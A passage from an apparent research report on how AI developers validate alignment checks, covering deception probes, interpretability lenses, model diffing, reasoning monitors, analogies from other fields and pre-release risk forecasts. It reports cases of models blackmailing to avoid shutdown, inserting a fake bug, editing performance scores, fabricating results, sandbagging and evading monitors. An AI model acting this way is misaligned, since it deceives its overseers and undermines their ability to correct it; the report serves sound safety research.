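They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they fear and train a probe for each. For an AI researcher, these might include hiding a failed experiment or understating its own ability. The approach can't help with a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is more optimistic and attributes the probes' fragility to narrow training data. In models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, probes trained on text in varied styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to transfer from one kind of lie to another, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie, which is when a developer most needs an internal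 check.

A probe can also score well by learning something other than deception. In *Rift* (2026), researchers trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as history. Every prompt for a lie used the same role-play wording, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the wording.

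### False alarms when deception is rare

Even a very good probe is usually wrong when it raises an alarm about something rare. Suppose that it catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 honest answers, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is:

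95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

Half of the alarms would be right if the probe flagged only about one honest answer in 10,500. Applying a second probe with the same accuracy to the flagged answers would raise the share of correct alarms to 47 percent if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two probes trained on similar examples would probably share many errors.

A probe like this can still help people decide what to read. Clymer's imagined company, with 10,000 research tasks a day, would get about 100 false alarms and one real one. Its staff could investigate them all, but they would need a way to recognise the real one. If the answer looks innocent and the probe's score is the only evidence against it, they may dismiss it with the others.

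Deciding whether to trust the model as a whole is harder. The probe would flag 1.0094 percent of this occasionally deceptive model's answers and 1 percent of an honest model's. A developer would need about nine million answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The developer would also need to know the probe's exact false-alarm rate on that model, which it could measure only if it already knew which answers were honest.

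### Features, descriptions and steering

Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what researchers have decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, and *f* measures how active it is. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so most values of *f* are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. This gives them a list of leads that somebody still has to interpret. Such a list helped a team in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

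Activation-describing models are meant to interpret another model's internal activity. Researchers train a second language model to take the first model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They train it on activations from texts whose content is known, so they can grade its answers. The answers are much easier to use than a list of features, but they can be fluent and wrong. The second model may also guess from the topic of the text, in which case its answers add nothing to reading the text itself.

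In July 2026, Anthropic published a related method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens translates an activation vector into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation vector *h* changes the final layer's activations at that token and the later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*:

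J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation vector by *J* estimates the vector's average effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step converts the result into scores for words. Averaging over contexts removes effects specific to any one of them. Unlike a describer, the lens needs no second model.

In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, remove it or swap it for another, and observe whether the behaviour changes. This can show that a pattern helps to cause a behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that the pattern accompanies it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant",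 Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The Anthropic team also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a honeypot where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 unaltered runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its internal activity. Its good behaviour in the unaltered runs had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though it still avoided blackmail in most of the altered runs.

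### Signs of planted objectives

The Jacobian lens can also detect some planted objectives on ordinary requests, which comes closer to detecting a disposition before it shows in behaviour. One model in Anthropic's study of verbalizable representations had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. The top ten words often included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared in the top ten for a model without this training.

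The researchers compared several stages of training and found that the words already appeared when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. The lens may have detected an early disposition to cheat or the subject of the documents. It found no signal on requests unrelated to coding, where this model does not misbehave, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed the problem.

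The other model was the one that Anthropic had trained to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a comparison model. An older method, the logit lens, listed neither word. But most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and the researchers already knew which two mattered, so a blind auditor might have overlooked them.

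Much of what a model does with ease also doesn't seem to pass through the activity that the lens reads, so the lens can miss it. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that activity while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude then named a French author when asked for someone who wrote in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

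### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model and can look for what changed between them, which is called model diffing. This is useful for successor models, because a developer with some experience of the old version mainly needs to know how the new one differs. Researchers can compare the two versions' activations, weights, or the scores they give to possible next tokens.

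*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares weights. The method subtracts each matrix of weights before fine-tuning from the same matrix afterwards, and splits the difference into components of decreasing size:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method then keeps only the largest component, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates a planted behaviour there. The researchers tested it on AuditBench's 56 models. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

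*Diff Mining* (2026), which compares next-token scores, also detected hidden objectives in fine-tuned models, including some that earlier diffing methods had missed. It is simpler and needs less compute than methods that train new components to compare activations. It uses a model's outputs rather than its internal activity, but these outputs include scores for words that the model would rarely write.

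A hidden objective would be hard to find by diffing a real successor, because months of ordinary training change almost everything about a model. The objective would be one of many changes and might not be the largest. The poor results on models trained on conversations suggest that diffing can miss even a planted behaviour.

### Use in audits before release

Developers have begun to apply these methods to models before release. Anthropic's study of verbalizable representations includes cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in a system's kernel. When it failed, it decided to insert a false one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system,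 and the lens listed "manipulation" as it typed the invented values.

An AI researcher could easily commit either offence, and nobody had planted them. But both were visible in the model's behaviour, so the lens helped explain known misconduct and wasn't needed to detect it. Finding "fake" in a transcript of fraud also doesn't show how often the word appears when a model does honest work, such as writing test data.

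The lens can also help auditors distinguish a lie from a sensible precaution. In a case from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, an auditor gave the model fabricated search results accusing Anthropic of disbanding its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model suspected the results were an attempt to manipulate it. That suspicion would explain why it omitted the results, but not why it made up the progress.

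Beyond individual cases, these methods are less clearly useful in audits. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools using internal activity helped with only some models.

### From planted examples to natural ones

The main difficulty is that researchers need known cases to validate a check, and nearly all of those cases are planted. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on sleeper agents is good at finding what Anthropic's training put into them. Nobody can measure its AUROC on models that learned to scheme in ordinary training, because researchers have no labelled set of such models. Reading activations lets researchers check a model without waiting for misconduct, but their confidence in the reading still depends on constructed evidence.

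One reply, as with auditing games, is to test each method on several unrelated model organisms, with some held back until the method is final. But strong evidence would require many models. If a check detected the flaw in all of seven independent models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To raise that lower bound to 95 percent, the check would have to detect the flaw in all of 59 models.

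Early attempts at this have had mixed results. On a small set of models trained or instructed to behave well only when monitored, simple detectors worked well in some cases and performed close to chance in others. The paper that introduced these models also proposes a precaution, which is to give the models' outputs to another AI system and ask it to pick out the flawed model. If it can, a successful detector may only be picking up the visible behaviour, so its success is a poor guide to how well it would work on models that hide their flaws better.

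As another safeguard, Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Their method, which trains a small share of the weights, distinguished the models in each pair, while two ways of prompting the models to reveal the behaviour did not. Matched pairs rule out the possibility that a method merely detects fine-tuning, but natural flaws may still look different from planted ones.

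Researchers can also use model organisms whose misbehaviour arose partly by itself. For example, much of the wider misconduct of the model that learned to cheat on code was a side effect of its training. Steering also helps, because if removing a pattern changes the model's behaviour, that pattern is unlikely to be just a by-product of how researchers wrote their examples. These tests do not remove the difficulty, but a method that passed them all would deserve much more trust than a probe that scored well on one planted backdoor.

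### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a developer can have another AI system read it for signs of misconduct. This doesn't require probes or interpreting activations, but it is a weaker check in principle, because the written reasoning is an output that a model can learn to control. Natarajan and colleagues point out that models can also reason without writing everything down.

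OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring while warning that it may not last. Gizmodo reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". By September 2026 it had already become less reliable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* cites the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most lengths of output, Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

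OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests measure what Astra can do when told to rather than what it is inclined to do, and OpenAI found that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

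That limit would give a developer some protection against an AI researcher that had to plan an elaborate deception over many days, but less against small acts of sabotage, such as changing one parameter so that an experiment fails. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The design of future models may make written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, letting the model do more computation before it writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki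 to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

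## How other fields have used tests in place of outcomes

Few AI researchers have done enough unsupervised work for anyone to compare their test results with how the work turned out. In other fields, programmers, airport operators, engineers and doctors adopted tests as a substitute for outcomes that are slow, rare or too dangerous to wait for, and researchers later checked how well the tests had predicted those outcomes.

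### Artificial faults in software

Programmers write automated tests to catch faults, but they can't count the faults that the tests miss. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and changes one small thing in each, such as by deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Each altered copy is a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests detect is the mutation score. This score corresponds to the detection rate for errors planted in AI research tasks.

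*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, along with 230,000 generated mutants. A developer who fixes a fault usually adds or strengthens a test to catch it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the new test should also catch mutants that the old tests missed. The new test did this for 73 percent of the faults.

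The mutation tools did not imitate 95 of the faults. Better tools could have imitated 32 of these, but Just and colleagues found no obvious way to imitate the other 63, of which 37 were incorrect algorithms. Mutation tools work by breaking a correct program in one place, so they can't easily produce a well-written program built on the wrong idea.

Just and colleagues also used software to write 35,141 sets of tests, and found that sets with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues objected that a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it is larger. In their data from nine programs, most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only sets of equal size, the correlations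 fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

The scores were still useful for choosing tests. For most faults, the top-scoring 10 percent of test sets caught the fault significantly more often than random sets of the same size. In those cases, the average advantage was 11 percentage points in Java programs and 46 in C programs. Papadakis and colleagues think the correlations are weak because only about 1 percent of mutants behave much like the real fault, and the rest add noise to the score.

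Researchers still disagree about how to account for test set size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a reply co-written by three of the researchers from the 2014 study, denies that size is a confounding variable and proposes a different way of adjusting for it. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still calls the mutation score a contested proxy. The same question arises with AI reviewers, since a reviewer that writes more will tend to find more errors, both planted and real. A developer who wants to know whether finding planted errors predicts finding real ones should therefore compare reviews of similar length.

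Google has used mutation testing since 2014, which allowed a larger study. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that the company's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of these bugs (70 percent), mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed and that the test written for the fix later caught. The developers would have had a warning, though nobody knows how often they would have acted on it.

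Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the remaining bugs and found no suitable kind of mutation for 23. They conclude that mutation testing helps to check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. Planted errors may likewise be a better guide to AI researchers' coding mistakes than to their badly chosen experiments. Tests can also be correlated. In Google's data, mutants of the same line usually all survive or all fail, so the company generates only one per line.

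How testers make the errors also matters. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. All the real faults came from one program, so the evidence is limited, but it runs against the worry that planted errors are too easy to detect. Language models can now write the mutants. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4's mutants improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30 percent over the best rule-based method. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), mutants written by models resemble real faults more closely, but they are less varied and more often contain invalid code.

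### Threat images at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that they almost never encounter. Many airports measure screeners' performance with threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded image of a prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The machine then shows screeners whether they found the projected item, missed it, or raised an alarm when there was no projected item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

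Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. The covert tests were also staged, so the comparison doesn't cover actual attackers, but they used real items and no artificial images.

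Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half (95 percent confidence interval roughly 25 to 72 percent). A screener with the average covert-test pass rate of 79 percent would then pass about 85 percent.

However, screeners did better on projected items than on real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an airport should not expect someone who finds 90 percent of the projected items to find 90 percent of real threats. The score is still useful for comparing screeners or following them over time.

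One likely reason is that some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic, and another researcher reported that screeners sometimes recognise them. Recognising a projected image is a human version of evaluation awareness, although a screener who spots a fake has no reason to behave differently with a real bomb.

Average success on projected items also rose over the four years, eventually reaching about 90 percent. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, since the airport had about 1,000 items for each type of machine and had to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. AI developers face the same problem when a new model does better on an old test that may have leaked into its training data.

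High scores made it harder to tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 93 projected images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. A test of AI researchers would likewise become less useful as the models' scores approached perfect.

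Buser and colleagues do not want projected images to replace covert tests, which remind screeners that some threats are real. A screener who sees only projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it projected nothing.

### Heat as a substitute for time

A manufacturer can't wait ten years to learn whether a component will last that long. In accelerated life testing, engineers expose components to more heat, humidity or voltage than they would meet in use, so that they fail sooner. Running many copies in parallel adds up more hours of use, but each copy is still used only briefly, whereas the extra stress is meant to age each copy faster.

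For heat, engineers often use an equation based on the work of the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who studied how temperature affects the speed of chemical reactions. It gives an acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Both temperatures are in kelvins. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier to the reaction that causes the failure, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

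Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C (328.15 K) in use and at 125 °C (398.15 K) in the test, and its activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts. Then Eₐ/k is about 8,123, and 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 is about 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, so the acceleration factor is e^4.35, or about 78. A 1,000-hour test, which takes six weeks, represents almost nine years of use.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy, which engineers estimate by testing at several temperatures or take from earlier work on the same kind of failure.

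| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 78 | 8.9 years |

The equation holds only if heat speeds up the same mechanism that will cause the failure in use. Suppose a chip has two weaknesses. One has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and destroys the chip after 1,000 hours in the oven. The other has an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts and would take 2,000 hours in the oven. The engineers see only the first and predict a life of almost nine years. In normal use, the second destroys the chip after about 12,900 hours, or a year and a half, because heat accelerated it far less than the first. A test can also underestimate a chip's life, if the oven melts a part that would have lasted indefinitely at 55 °C.

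Such predictions can differ widely from experience, as they did for hard disks. Manufacturers quoted average lifetimes of 1 to 1.5 million hours, extrapolated partly from accelerated tests. Those lifetimes imply that at most 0.88 percent of disks fail each year. In 2007 Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson published a study of replacement records for about 100,000 disks. Replacement rates were usually above 1 percent a year, often 2 to 4 percent, and as high as 13 percent at some sites. Customers replace some disks that still work, which explains part of the gap.

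In the same year, Eduardo Pinheiro and colleagues studied Google's disks and found that, across most of the temperature range, hotter disks failed no more often than cooler ones, and often failed less. Nobody had assigned the disks to temperatures at random, so other differences may explain the pattern. But if heat was not the main cause of failure in data centres, an extrapolation based on heat would have been unreliable there.

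### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A trial to test whether a drug prevents deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers can finish much sooner if they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, is a common surrogate for strokes.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and many doctors assumed that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. Its investigators first tried drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose beats were suppressed to either the drug that had done so or a placebo. Every drug had therefore already passed the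 surrogate test, suppressing the extra beats, in the patient who received it.

The investigators stopped the trial early for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular heart rhythms, the danger the drugs were supposed to reduce, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The usual explanation is that the drugs slowed electrical signals in damaged hearts, which provoked fatal rhythms even as the drugs suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats.

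The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate has to do if it is to replace the real outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, and let *f* stand for a probability distribution. Statisticians usually state his criteria as four conditions:

- The treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment changes the true outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
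- The surrogate is associated with the true outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 percent of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 3 percent of those without. A drug that suppresses the extra beats in everyone should cut deaths from 6 to 3 percent if it affects survival only through those beats. If it also causes fatal rhythms in 5 percent of patients, about 8 percent die. Extra beats predict death among untreated patients equally well whether or not the drug causes fatal rhythms, so studying those patients could not have revealed the harm.

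Checking the last condition requires trials that measure both the surrogate and the true outcome, so researchers must wait for outcomes in early trials before they can rely on the surrogate in later ones. They came to accept blood pressure as a surrogate after trials of several kinds of drug found that lowering it reduced strokes. An accepted surrogate can still fail for a new drug. Torcetrapib lowered "bad" cholesterol by about a quarter, a change that had saved lives when statins produced it. In a trial of about 15,000 patients that ended in 2006, 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the control group.

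### Conditions for valid substitution

These fields differ too much from AI research to prove whether tests of AI researchers will work. They do suggest three conditions for a developer to check: that testers know the mechanism linking the test to the outcome, that they have calibrated the test against real outcomes, and that the subject does not behave differently because it is being tested.

AI researchers come closest to meeting the condition on mechanism in crisp work. Finding a planted bug and finding a natural one both involve reading code and noticing that it does the wrong thing, so it is reasonable to expect skill at one to carry over to the other. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model's behaviour in a honeypot relates to what it would do with real power. Testers sometimes put models under unusual pressure to bring out misbehaviour sooner, much as engineers use heat to make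 parts fail sooner. But testers have no equivalent of the activation energy that engineers use to convert the failure rate under heat into the rate in normal use. A prompt that provokes scheming may reveal a readiness to follow dramatic instructions, and a model might scheme in ordinary work for some other reason.

Prentice's last condition applies directly to training. Let *Z* be a change in training, *S* the score on a safety test and *T* the model's conduct in real use. The test can replace the outcome only if two models with the same score behave equally well in real use, however their developers trained them. Training against the test could easily violate this condition, which is another reason for developers to keep some tests out of training.

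Calibration is feasible for common mistakes. A company could plant bugs in its code, record which AI reviewers catch them, and check whether the reviewers that catch more planted bugs also miss fewer of the bugs that later surface in use. Calibration is much harder for rare misconduct, because it needs failures as well as successes. The airport study recorded roughly 250 misses in 1,184 covert tests, and its estimate was still imprecise. If an AI researcher sabotaged one task in 1,000, a developer would need about 250,000 tasks to collect 250 failures, and would have to recognise every one. The limits described earlier on proving that failures are rare therefore also apply to checking the tests.

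A test's calibration can also stop being valid when the thing being tested changes. Engineers who change a component's material have to measure its activation energy again, and torcetrapib shows that a surrogate that worked for one class of drug can mislead with another. A successor model may be similar enough to its predecessor for the old calibration to hold, but its developer would be assuming this until it had outcomes from the new model.

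Even where the tests worked, they were better for comparison than for predicting failure rates. Mutation scores helped programmers choose better tests, and projected threat images helped airports identify better screeners, but neither showed what share of real faults or threats would be missed. Tests of AI researchers may likewise show which of two models reviews code better long before they can show how many errors either will miss.

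Mutated programs and chips in burn-in ovens can't change their behavior because they are part of a test. Airport screeners can, since they know they are monitored and may work more carefully as a result. This distorts the measurement little if they can't tell which bags will contain a projected item, because they then search real bags just as carefully. Current AI models can often tell tests from real tasks, as the honeypot experiments showed.

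The airport scores measure how well screeners search when they want to find the threat. A screener who had taken a bribe to let one particular bag through could have an excellent score, and would probably pass the covert tests too. Airports address that risk separately, through background checks and by having several people share responsibility for security. A developer worried about scheming has the same problem, because planting more errors of the same kind would measure an AI's skill without showing whether it is loyal.

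## What developers' assessments predicted and what happened in use

AI developers can now calibrate their tests against a few outcomes. They have published assessments of their models, watched those models in use and reported several serious failures.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are an early version of a safety case for AI. They assess the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe.

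Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The company did not yet depend on the report's argument, because it expected to need one only for models above a certain threshold of ability in AI research, and Opus 4 was below it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same would hold for later models within a specified scope. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic expected its next models to come close to the threshold, and NDTV (2026) quotes its commitment to write sabotage reports for future frontier models.

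Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 combines deployment history with constructed tests. It starts with expectations based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model on purpose. It then cites Anthropic's tests before deployment, which revealed some misbehaviour in particular contexts but no dangerous, coherent goals. Finally, it argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, makes its case about sabotage in the same way.

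Experience with earlier models provides a starting estimate for a new model only to the extent that it resembles them. Testing the new model provides more direct evidence, but a clean result is weak evidence if the model could have deceived the testers.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 could not deceive its testers, in part because the model is unreliable at complex tasks. That reason weakens as models improve, so equally clean test results would justify less confidence in a more capable successor. Anthropic also expects some flaws to be especially hard to catch, such as narrow misbehaviour planted by poisoning the training data. Its audit of overt saboteurs supports the more limited claim that it would notice a model that made little attempt to hide its sabotage.

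METR examined an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report generally represents the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and recommends its review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. An outside reviewer who sees redacted material can find gaps in an argument that the public could not. But METR posted its reviews about a month after Anthropic published the report, so until then the public had only Anthropic's own account.

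OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers also make safety cases for training. There would be less direct evidence for these, because the finished model doesn't exist when training starts. The developer would have to argue from earlier models, tests on partly trained versions and the containment around the training run.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the risk from Opus 4.6 was low but not negligible. Later experience can hardly confirm or refute this. Suppose one analyst puts the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. The first is then 99.9 percent confident that the model will be retired without contributing to one, and the second is 99 percent confident, so that outcome would barely favour either estimate. A useful check requires predictions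 that ordinary use could contradict.

### Predicted and measured rates in ChatGPT

OpenAI has predicted how often a new model would misbehave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the last reply. An AI grader then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the model's release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations. OpenAI later replayed its staff's coding tasks in the same way to test Astra.

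The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation.

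Williams and colleagues compared their method with that forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did better on the kinds whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate on eight of 11. It also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted seven. This advantage matters because developers most need a forecast when the new model differs from the old one, but it rests on few cases.

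The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less.

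That is a warning for anyone who tests AI researchers, because these systems constantly work with tools, files and other people's code. Williams and colleagues did make the simulation more realistic in a separate test on coding work inside OpenAI. They used the same realism check that OpenAI later applied to Astra's transcripts, in which a model has to pick the real transcript. At first, the model chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original transcript, the code as it had been at the time and records of similar calls.

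Outsiders can make forecasts without a company's private records, but these are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

These figures all measure how well the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

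### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three does not take near misses into account. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply contains the unwanted behaviour. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request might still have a one in 1,000 chance of complying. The prompts with the highest probabilities account for much of the danger, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones.

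Let *p(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large *n* it roughly follows a power law:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. If *p* is 0.1 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 1 percent for the worst in 1,000, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, *p* will be about 4.6 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000. A developer could predict this even if the model had refused every request in the test.

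To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. They treated a small sample as the test and a larger one as the deployment. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also tried 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how often each made it choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question.

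| Forecast | Size of error |
|---|---|
| Rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT (Williams and colleagues) | 1.5 times, median |
| The worst of these for GPT-5.4 | 21 times |
| Share of requests likely to elicit dangerous information, from 1,000 requests (Jones and colleagues) | About 6 times, average |
| Chance of at least one dangerous reply, from 1,000 requests (Jones and colleagues) | About 20 times, average |
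| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice (Jones and colleagues) | About 11 times, average |

The averages for Jones and colleagues were converted from errors on a logarithmic scale. A prediction that is off by a factor of 11 would be useless for comparing two similar models, but a developer could still use it to judge whether to expect one failure a year or thousands.

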